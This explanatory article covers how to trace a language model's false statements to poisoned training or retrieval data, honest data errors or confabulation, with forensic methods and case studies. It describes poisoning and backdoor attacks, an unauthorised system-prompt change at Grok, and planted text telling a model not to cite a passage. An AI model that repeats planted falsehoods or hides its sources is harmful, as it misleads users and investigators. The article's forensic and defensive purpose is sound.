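# Tracing a language model's false statement to poisoned data, honest data errors or confabulation

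## Three causes of a false statement and how they differ

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text one piece at a time, following patterns in its training data. A false statement in its output may come from text that somebody planted in the training data to change what the model produces, which is called data poisoning. It may come from an honest mistake in the training data, such as a misprint or a bad translation. Or the model may have produced it even though no training text makes that claim, which is called confabulation.

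People often call false statements from all three causes "hallucination". Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, apply the word to any fluent output that is inaccurate or lacks outside support, and they look for causes at every stage from data collection to answering. Such a broad term doesn't help much in tracing a particular false statement to its source, which matters because the remedy depends on it. Poisoned data is a security incident, an honest error in the data needs correcting, and a made-up answer has no faulty document behind it to correct.

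### How a model comes to produce a sentence

A language model is a mathematical function. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the function takes these tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". The function's adjustable numbers are called weights, and large models have billions of them. The weights contain nothing like a list of facts with sources attached, so tracing a statement takes work.

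Pretraining gives the weights most of their content. Developers start with random weights, run the model over an enormous collection of text (the corpus), and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows. The loss measures how far off the predictions are:

loss = average of −log p(actual next token, given the text before it)

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. After each batch of text, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss measures only agreement with the corpus, training makes a false sentence that recurs there more probable in the same way as a true one.

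Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list this copying of errors under "garbage in, garbage out". Their main result is a separate proof that pretraining would lead to some errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true, so false output does not by itself indicate false data.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on a smaller, selected set of material, such as sample conversations or specialist documents, or reward it for answers that raters prefer. This fine-tuning adjusts the same weights and can remove a falsehood learned in pretraining or introduce a new one.

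The software answers a question by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Because the draw depends on a random seed, the same question can get different answers on different tries. Operators can reduce the randomness or switch it off, and then the answers agree no matter how evenly the model spread its probabilities.

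Many chatbots also use retrieval, which fetches web pages or stored documents when a question arrives and adds them to the model's input. A false page retrieved this way is a fourth possible source of a false statement, and it does not change the model's weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of a financial assistant that starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, which could be explained by either a poisoned fine-tuning set or a corrupted entry in the retrieval store.

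### One wrong dose, three histories

Suppose a chatbot tells a nurse that the maximum daily dose of dolvarine, an invented drug, is 200 mg. The correct figure is 20 mg.

In one history, a saboteur posted several hundred web pages that looked like patient leaflets and gave the dose as 200 mg, and the developer's crawler collected them. These pages are poisoned data: training documents that someone planted or altered to change what the model says or does. A small number may be enough. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. They scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks, so routine testing would not have caught the bad dose. *Adversarial prompt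 and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes the same failure of benchmarks to detect models fine-tuned on bad advice about vaccines, drugs and medical tests.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents an attack needed stayed roughly constant as the datasets grew. But these attacks planted backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The constant number may not apply to a planted false dose, because every correct leaflet in the corpus contradicts it.

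A false statement can also come from a benign data error, which is a falsehood in the training data that nobody put there to influence a model. For example, scanning software might miss the decimal point in an old leaflet that reads "20.0 mg", and a dozen drug-information sites might then copy the dose as "200 mg".

A real example of an honest data error is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced it to two journal articles from the 1950s. The digitising process had joined "vegetative" in one column of print to "electron" in another. The phrase reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When given snippets of the original articles, OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently completed them with the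 phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded that the phrase most likely entered the training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages.

Retraction Watch (2025), which reports on scientific misconduct, found nearly two dozen articles with the phrase and treats it as a sign of paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. Those articles may well be dishonest, but paper mills target journals, not language models, so the phrase still counts as a benign data error in the model's training data.

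In the last history, no document gives 200 mg as the maximum. Dolvarine is obscure, the corpus mentions it only a handful of times without a dose, and the model produces a plausible number. This is a confabulation, a false statement that the model makes up because it lacks the knowledge and that no training document asserts. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three tries. The real date is in autumn. They attribute such errors partly to training and grading that reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

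Published definitions of confabulation conflict. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad data. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* likewise describes a model answering without enough knowledge and contradicting itself across tries. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) uses nearly the opposite definition, counting an output as confabulation when it stays wrong whatever anyone changes at the time of answering. All three connect the word with missing or poorly learned knowledge. For tracing, the definition should keep that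 connection and treat whether the answer varies as evidence about the cause rather than as part of the definition.

### What would have happened otherwise

Each diagnosis implies what would happen if the same model were trained again without any of the documents that give 200 mg as the maximum dose. If the chatbot had learned the falsehood from those documents, whether through sabotage or a bad scan, it should stop repeating it. If it had confabulated, the wrong answers should continue, because there were no such documents to delete. A confabulation does depend on the corpus in a diffuse way, since the habit of writing doses as round numbers comes from thousands of leaflets, but no small set of those leaflets contains the claim.

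Removing the false pages may not make a learned falsehood vanish completely. Suppose the chatbot gives 200 mg in 92 answers out of 100. If the corpus also holds correct leaflets, retraining without the false pages may bring that down to zero. If it holds none, the model guesses, and 200 mg might still come up 7 times in 100, alongside 50 mg and 100 mg. We should therefore expect a learned falsehood to fall to the level of guessing. The deletion also has to be complete. When forty pages carry the same figure, removing one may change nothing, even though that page contributed to the falsehood.

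Poisoned data and honest data errors can have the same effect on a model. Suppose a saboteur's page and a badly scanned leaflet contain identical words and occupy the same place in the corpus. Training would compute the same loss, make the same adjustments and produce exactly the same weights in both cases, so no test of the model, however advanced, could tell them apart. The cases differ only in why the document exists, and the evidence for that comes from sources such as account records and page histories. A backdoor with a bizarre trigger would be hard to explain as an accident, but the investigator would still be inferring a person's purpose from what that person left behind.

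| | Poisoned data | Benign data error | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers to one question | Mostly the same false dose | Mostly the same false dose | Often several different doses, sometimes one favourite guess |
| Matching text in the corpus | Present, in planted or altered documents | Present, often as copies of one faulty original | Absent, or there by coincidence |
| Effect of removing that text | The false dose disappears or falls to the level of guessing | The false dose disappears or falls to the level of guessing | Little or none |
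| History of the documents | Someone wrote or altered them to influence a model | A scanning fault, mistranslation, myth or other error with no model in view | No source document to trace |

Repeated answers are the easiest evidence in the table to collect, but they can mislead in both directions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) points out that where correct facts are rare in the corpus, or appear in inconsistent forms, a false continuation can become more probable than the true one. The model could then give the same made-up dose nearly every time. A falsehood that the model learned only weakly might alternate with the right answer and look like guesswork. Matching text can also mislead, because a large corpus can easily contain "200 mg" one line away from the drug's name for reasons unrelated to the maximum dose.

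### Cases that fall under more than one heading

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two unreviewed papers, one of which stated outright that everything in it was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the first results came that April, when Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

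The team planted those pages to see what models would do with them, so their purpose makes them poisoned data. But no other text about bixonimania existed, so without the pages, a chatbot asked about it might well have made up a different account. The pages explain the particular story about blue light and screens. A removal test would have to check for that story, since the answer could be false with or without the pages.

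Training may also have had little to do with it. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström starts her account with Common Crawl and the training data. But a few months is a short time for a page to get through a crawl, a training run and a product release, so retrieval seems the more likely route for those first answers.

Confabulations can also become training data. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They measured how far the share of references matching no real publication had risen since before chatbots became common, and from that increase they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 alone. Of the unmatched references in 2,241 biology preprints, 85.3% remained in the published versions. Zhao and colleagues note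 that developers often train on these same open collections, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that an earlier model's mistakes become entrenched when a later one trains on them as fact. An invented reference is then a confabulation in the first model and a benign data error in the second, so a diagnosis always applies to a statement from one particular model.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a data error or a model's confabulation came first. Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, examined a nonexistent education paper with 43 citations, some from articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Tay suspects human carelessness but distrusts the dates because the citing journals are of poor quality. The paper seems to be the "phantom article" in the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026), which Ben Williamson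 kept finding attributed to him. Tay doubts that such rare errors reach models through pretraining, and knows of no study that has tested this. Retrieval can spread them, however. The free version of ChatGPT gave Tay a response that described the paper as real and used a web page citing it as evidence.

### Scoring a test that tells causes apart

All tests for separating these causes make mistakes, and researchers mostly report the mistakes with two numbers. Suppose a test scores each false answer, and a higher score means the model is more likely to have learned the falsehood. In a trial on nine answers of known origin, the four learned falsehoods score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five confabulations score 0.7, 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.1.

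AUC (also written AUROC) is the chance that a test scores a random positive case, here a learned falsehood, above a random negative one, here a confabulation. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The learned falsehood scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.85.

An investigator has to pick a cutoff to act on the scores. At a cutoff of 0.5, the test flags three of the four learned falsehoods but also wrongly flags one of the five confabulations, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the cutoff to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the test then misses half the learned falsehoods.

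The false positive rate matters most when clean documents far outnumber poisoned ones, as they do in a training corpus. Suppose a test for poisoned documents has a false positive rate of 1% and is run on a million documents, of which a hundred are poisoned. Even if it catches all hundred, it also flags about 10,000 clean documents, so about 99 of every 100 flags are wrong.

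## Secure the evidence and rule out the prompt and retrieved pages

When the nurse reports that the chatbot gave 200 mg as the maximum dose of dolvarine, an investigator should first save the text that the model received along with the question. That text may exist only for the few seconds the model takes to answer, while the training data will probably still exist next month. The text could also explain the error by itself. The operator might have put a wrong figure in the chatbot's standing instructions, the nurse might have pasted in a faulty note, or a web search might have returned a bad page. The investigator should then test whether any of this material produced the false dose.

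### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by what the investigator can access. An investigator with white-box access, such as the developer, has the model's weights and its training data. Grey-box access covers the logs, instructions, document stores and settings of a deployed system, but not the weights. A hospital that licenses somebody else's model usually has grey-box access. A regulator or the nurse has black-box access and can see only the inputs and outputs. Real cases are often mixed, and an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the instructions.

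Access limits how firmly an investigator can state a conclusion. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case of a financial assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, the developer links the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning examples and reports high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant works from logs, finds that the suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour alone, and reports medium confidence. The regulator can show that the bad advice is systematic but cannot tell whether it comes from the weights or the input, so its confidence is low. These grades are judgements without measured error rates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their procedure "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and have not evaluated it on a set of real investigations.

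White-box access is also less useful when the suspected cause is the input, because the hospital may have logged the instructions and the retrieved pages, while the company that trained the model may have neither.

### What to save first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime first collect the evidence that disappears fastest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt that rule to AI systems in a nine-step order, shown in the table for the dolvarine answer.

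| Order | Evidence | In the dolvarine case | Chance of recovering it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips running the model | The model's internal state as it produced "200 mg" | Almost none without recording equipment already in place |
| 2 | The assembled input | Standing instructions, the nurse's question and any retrieved pages | Good only if the serving software logged it |
| 3 | Network and tool traffic in transit | The search request and the pages that came back | Good only if someone was capturing traffic |
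| 4 | Memory of the host computer | The state of the software around the model | Possible in principle, with immature tools |
| 5 | Serving logs | The request, the response and which model handled it | Good if logging was on |
| 6 | The retrieval store | The hospital's indexed drug leaflets | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7 | Records of tool use and the chatbot's saved memory | Past searches and stored notes about the nurse | Depends on the software |
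| 8 | Weights and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | The model itself | Good for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and records of how the developer processed it | The crawl that may contain false leaflets | Good, but usually only for the developer |

The order is a problem for the injured party because the training data at the bottom of the table, which lasts longest and is often the best evidence of poisoning, normally stays with the developer. The evidence nearest the incident is lost unless somebody arranged to log it beforehand. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU AI Act pushes operators to keep such logs, since Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically.

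The investigator preserves static files as in other forensic work, by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and recording who has handled the copy. A retrieval store needs a dated snapshot. If the chatbot searched the open web, the investigator should also save every page it cited, because a site owner may correct or delete a page within hours of a complaint.

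The provider may also update or retire the model between the incident and the investigation, sometimes without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply a verifiable, timestamped record that links an answer to the exact model version, settings and retrieved material behind it. No standard way to do this exists, so an investigator with only black-box access often has to assume that the current model is the one that gave the answer.

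### Replaying the answer

Replay means giving the model the same input again and then changing one part at a time. Every run should use the same model version, system instructions (the operator's standing text, which users normally cannot see), conversation history and sampling settings. Answers vary from run to run, so each condition needs repeated runs. The following results are invented, with fifty runs per row.

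| Input | Answers giving 200 mg | Answers giving 170 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as logged | 46 | 0 |
| Search off, no retrieved pages | 2 | 0 |
| All pages except leaflet A | 45 | 0 |
| All pages except leaflets A and B | 3 | 0 |
| All pages, with A and B edited to read 170 mg | 1 | 44 |

The first row checks that the error still occurs. If it did not, the system would have changed since the incident, and the other rows would be hard to interpret. With search off, the false dose nearly disappears, so the retrieved pages account for most of it. Removing leaflet A alone has no effect because leaflet B gives the same figure. The last row is the most convincing because the model's answers changed when the investigator changed the leaflets, and a model is unlikely to guess 170 mg. Editing one number also largely avoids a problem with deleting a page, which changes the length and subject matter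 of the input and could affect the answer that way.

If 200 mg had still come up 45 times with search off, the retrieved pages would not be needed to explain it. If the figure was not in the instructions or the question either, it would have to come from the weights, as a learned falsehood or a confabulation. A result of 20 out of 50 would suggest that both the weights and the pages contributed. Even a result of zero would not prove that the model never gives the false answer with search off, because an answer with a true rate of 6% will fail to appear in fifty runs about one time in twenty-two.

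If the software reports token probabilities, the investigator can measure the model's own contribution without counting answers. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) suggests calculating the answer's probability when the model gets the question with no supporting text. A high probability means that the model's internal knowledge helped to produce the answer.

Replay can mislead if switching off search changes the task. Many operators instruct a chatbot to answer only from the documents supplied, so with no documents it may refuse even if the falsehood is in its weights. Replacing the retrieved pages with correct or irrelevant ones of similar length keeps the task closer to the original. The wording of the question needs a separate test, because a question such as "Is the maximum 200 mg?" supplies the figure under investigation.

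Investigators should test the system prompt in a separate run. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt on 14 May, telling it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing its prompts. A search of the training data would surely have found text about the same conspiracy theory, and an investigator could easily have blamed that text. But the claims started suddenly and appeared across unrelated conversations, which fits a change of instructions much better. This explanation comes from xAI, but anyone with the old and new prompts could check it by replaying the same questions with each.

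### Tracing an answer to particular passages

A chatbot may receive fifty passages with one question, and testing every combination by hand is impossible. The obvious shortcut is to leave out one passage at a time and score each by the drop in the answer's probability:

score of a passage = p(answer, given all passages) − p(answer, given all the others)

This fails in the dolvarine example. Either leaflet A or leaflet B is enough to make the model answer 200 mg, so removing only one leaves the probability of that answer almost unchanged, and both score near zero. Giving the model each passage alone would identify both leaflets. But that test misses passages that produce the answer only together, such as one stating that dolvarine has the same limit as a second drug and another giving that drug's limit as 200 mg.

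Shapley values, a method from game theory, handle both situations. The investigator adds the passages in many random orders and averages how much each one raises the probability of the answer when added. If A and B are duplicates, whichever is added first raises the probability from about 0 to 1. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 0.5. If the answer needs both, the one added second raises the probability instead, and each again scores 0.5.

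The drawback is that this takes many model runs. TracLLM reduces the number: it divides the passages into groups, scores each group, keeps the few that score highest, halves those and repeats until only single passages remain. It also combines Shapley values with the two simpler methods and takes the highest score.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM by planting five false passages per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts and retrieving fifty passages for each question. TracLLM flagged the five most suspicious. On three sets of questions, 78% to 89% of the passages it flagged were planted (its precision), and it found about the same share of the planted passages (its recall). Leaving out one passage at a time scored only 24% to 34%. Testing each passage alone scored 75% to 87%, nearly as well as TracLLM, and took about two seconds instead of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes. TracLLM was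 clearly better when two planted passages worked together, finding 91% of them, compared with 36% for testing each passage alone.

TracLLM returns a fixed number of suspect passages, regardless of how many were planted. When the team planted only one, TracLLM found it 92% of the time, but precision fell to 18% because at least four of the five passages it returned were not planted. Deleting the returned passages and asking the question again is therefore a necessary check. In one trial with three planted passages per question, deletion reduced the rate of the false answer from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% rate without an attack. In another, the rate fell only from 39% to 16%, compared with 9% without an attack.

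Asking a chatbot which passage it used is less dependable. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly cited 88% of the planted passages on one set of questions, but only 50% after they added the words "Do not cite this passage" to the planted text. An investigator can save and test the pages linked beneath a chatbot's answer, but cannot tell from the links alone which page caused the error.

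A faster method uses the model's attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each token draws on the others. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) average only the strongest weights in each passage and repeat the calculation on random subsets of the passages, so that duplicates do not split the attention between them. On one dataset, they report precision and recall of 0.95, against 0.80 for TracLLM, in about 10 seconds per answer instead of more than 100. The method needs access to the model's internals, so for a closed model they propose running an open one such as Llama 3.1 8B instead, though the result then shows what influenced the substitute.

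*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which doesn't need access to the model's internals. It uses a language model to check whether each retrieved passage promotes the reported wrong answer. The program removes the flagged passages, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until it has a full set with none flagged. Across three attacks and three datasets, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly, with false positive rates of at most 2.7%. A 2.7% false positive rate would flag far too many clean documents in a whole training corpus, but RAGForensics checks perhaps ten passages per question.

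"Poisoned" is too strong a word for what RAGForensics detects. Its prompt instructs the judging model to ignore whether a passage is true, and the procedure doesn't examine who wrote the passage or why. A leaflet with an honest misprint would get the same flag as a saboteur's page. This is useful for finding the source of an error, as long as nobody treats the flag as proof of sabotage.

Zhang and colleagues also use RAGForensics to recognise errors that do not come from the store. They remove the flagged passages and ask again, and if the wrong answer persists, they conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion is too strong for tracing a falsehood to its origin, because the answer could still come from poisoned training data or from a poisoned passage that RAGForensics missed.

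Much of the same team later reported that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between a passage and the false answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) propose a replacement, RAGOrigin, in *Who Taught the Lie?* It averages three scores: the passage's similarity to the question, how well it predicts the question's wording, and how probable it makes the wrong answer. RAGOrigin also examines passages ranked too low to reach the model, since these could move up and cause the same error once the operator deletes those above them. It then splits the candidates into two clusters and labels the higher-scoring one poisoned. It will do this even when the model confabulated and no passage caused the error, so it makes sense to run RAGOrigin only after replay has implicated the retrieved text.

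### Comparing dates: bixonimania

A model cannot have learned a claim from a document published after its training cut-off, the date of the newest material in its training data. An investigator can therefore compare the cut-off with the date the claim was first published. If the claim was published after the cut-off and the model still repeats its details, those details probably came from retrieval or the prompt. If it was published earlier, they could also have come from the training data.

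The invented eye condition bixonimania suits this test because it has a known starting date. The first blog post went up in mid-March 2024, and Smithsonian magazine dates the first chatbot answers to April. The team's first fake paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 26 April. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), which carries the invented names Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, followed on 6 May. The first paper could have influenced answers only in the last few days of April, and the second came too late to influence any that month. Most of the April answers must therefore have drawn on the blog posts, if they drew on anything the team published.

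The training cut-offs suggest retrieval. eDiscovery Today's *Knowledge Cutoff and ChatGPT* (2024) gives December 2023 as the stated cut-off for GPT-4, three months before the first post. Copilot's answer to Virtualization Review (2024) gave 2021 as the date of its last update and Bing as its source for newer information. Microsoft explains that Copilot turns a user's prompt into a short Bing query when web search is on. For Google's Gemini, the only evidence is timing, since the first post was at most about six weeks old when the chatbot answered. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots picked up even the blog posts "immediately", which live search explains far better than training does.

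Stated cut-offs are only approximate. eDiscovery Today found that GPT-4 had information about a death in March 2023 but not about one in April 2023, eight months before its supposed limit. GPT-4o reported a death in November 2023, despite an October cut-off, because it had searched online. An investigator can test the real limit by turning search off and asking about dated events. A cut-off date that the chatbot itself gives, such as Copilot's 2021, could also be false. Some developers publish more than one date. The technology magazine Stuff notes that Anthropic gives two for Claude, one of which marks where its knowledge is most complete and reliable. The timing test requires the last date on which any material could have entered training, including later fine-tuning.

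The test is of little use for tracing bixonimania in newer models. Stuff lists a cut-off of December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, more than a year and a half after the fake papers appeared. Such a model could have learned about the disease in training, found it in a search, or both.

Another possible explanation for the April answers is that the question itself prompted the chatbots to invent them. Some of the answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, according to Smithsonian magazine. A model could have produced Copilot's reply, that the condition was rare and intriguing, from the name alone. To check for this, an investigator can ask the chatbot about several other made-up diseases and count how often it treats them as real. If it does so readily, its agreement that bixonimania exists is weak evidence that it encountered the posts.

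Specific details are stronger evidence of a source. The first fake paper says the condition affects about 1 in 90,000 people. If a chatbot gives that figure when the question doesn't include it, the figure almost certainly came from that paper or a copy of it. Describing the symptoms without naming the disease is an even better test, because no model would produce the name "bixonimania" by chance. When Osmanovic Thunström tried this, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They gave the invented name only after the conversation had ruled those out and turned to screens and blue light. Those answers show that the planted text reached the chatbots somehow.

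### The Pravda network and data voids

People have also confused training with retrieval in a public dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported testing ten chatbots on false claims from the network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

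Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed the result to training, but the NewsGuard passage that Axios quotes mentions both search results and web crawlers. A count of false answers cannot show which of the two was responsible.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found much lower rates in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the story. NewsGuard's own narrow prompts produced 14 of these 34 responses, and the other 20 came from prompts the researchers had modelled on obscure Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories in Armenia.

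The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the prompts and chatbots differed. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, and that it mixed repeated claims with claims the chatbots had flagged as false. The Decoder's breakdown separates those categories, which weakens the second objection, but nobody can recheck the scoring without the prompts. The 416 responses are less informative than 416 independent ones would be, because they come from only 13 prompts and three of the four chatbots seldom changed their verdict when asked again.

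Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They see little evidence for "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web with falsehoods for models to absorb. They reason that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

That inference is weak when applied to the model's weights. The researchers used the ordinary web versions of the chatbots, which had live search, and a cited link mainly reflects what the search returned. A model that had learned a Pravda story in training could repeat it without citing anything. Only four responses used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 of the 21 false answers must have had some other basis. The false answers and the Pravda citations also came mostly from different chatbots.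 Gemini's rate of 13.5% in both cities works out to 14 of the 21 false answers, while Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations.

Successful poisoning would also show up first on narrow topics, because the training data contains thousands of accurate reports to counter a false claim about a famous event but may contain none to counter one about an obscure laboratory. Both theories therefore predict the pattern that Alyukov and colleagues observed, and both could be true. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how propagandists exploit data voids by filling fringe outlets with a story until AI systems pick it up. Alyukov and colleagues also acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose.

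Counting links to known Pravda sites probably understates the role of propaganda in search as well. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders examined 2,183 search results in nine languages for support of Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist of propaganda sites missed most of the supporting pages because the same narratives also appeared on mainstream sites. Since the Pravda network mostly copies other outlets, a chatbot could easily find one of its stories on another site.

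The study gives good reason to doubt that ordinary users often meet these claims, at least in the chatbots of spring 2025. Finding out whether the claims had entered the weights requires a different experiment. Researchers would put the same prompts to the same model versions with search on and with search off, and include some stories that first appeared after each model's cut-off. If a model repeats a story only when search is on, the story came from retrieval. This distinction matters in practice. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the Pravda sites from its training data, but a chatbot built on that model could still repeat a Pravda story if its search engine returned one.

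## Test whether the falsehood was learned or made up on the spot

After using replay to trace the 200 mg answer to the weights, the investigator has to find out whether the model learned the false dose from its training data or is guessing. The simplest test is to ask the question many times, but the answers can mislead.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false ones. Any language model can act as a sorter, because it gives each statement a probability, and a program can accept the statements above some threshold and reject the rest. A model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods. Leaving prompts aside, they prove that

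share of output that is false ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The sorting error is measured on a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly and δ is zero, at least 0.200 − 0.003, or 19.7%, of the birthdays it writes will be false.

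Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern. A model can work out spelling rules from examples, but other people's birthdays reveal nothing about Adam Kalai's. For arbitrary facts like these, the researchers derive a bound that holds with at least 99% probability:

share of answers that are false ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of examples about people who appear only once, and w is the number of possible wrong answers. Suppose N is 100 million, s is a fifth, and δ is again zero. The bound is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180, so the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the bound drops below 8%, so it is much more informative for large training sets.

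The number of people who appear only once in the corpus gives an estimate of how many are missing from it, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in the corpus concern someone who appears only once, about a fifth of future questions should concern someone it never mentions. The model can only guess dates for those missing people, though it may well reproduce a date that appeared once.

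This proof assumes true training data and applies to models straight after pretraining. Such a model is unlikely to write "I don't know", because people who write about birthdays usually give a date. Later training could teach it to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right still has a higher expected score than declining. They propose penalizing wrong answers. With a nine-point penalty, a model that is 50% sure would lose four points on average by answering, so it should decline.

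According to the theory, a model is more likely to confabulate a dose for dolvarine than for aspirin, since large models rarely get frequently mentioned facts wrong. The theory can't show whether a particular answer was confabulated, and it doesn't guarantee that a model's guesses will vary. Kalai and colleagues reproduce measurements from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, so a finished chatbot may repeat a guess more consistently than its knowledge justifies.

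### Measuring how much the answers vary

Counting different wordings would overstate the variation, since "never exceed 200 mg a day" and "the daily limit is 200 mg" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues introduced, counts differences in meaning instead. The investigator samples several answers to the same question with the model's randomness switched on. A language model or a smaller specialised program then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The last step is to calculate the entropy of the groups:

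H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose ten answers all give 200 mg in different words. They form one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Now suppose seven answers give 200 mg, two give 50 mg and one gives 100 mg:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different doses would score 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. This version needs only the text of the answers, so the nurse could use it. An investigator with access to token probabilities can weight the answers by probability instead of counting them.

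Grouping can flag a confabulation even when the answers do not conflict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave only 1998. The program put these in separate groups and therefore flagged a confabulation. When the answer is a single dose, the investigator can avoid most of this problem by comparing the numbers directly.

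The original 2024 study tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer text by splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and generating questions about each claim.

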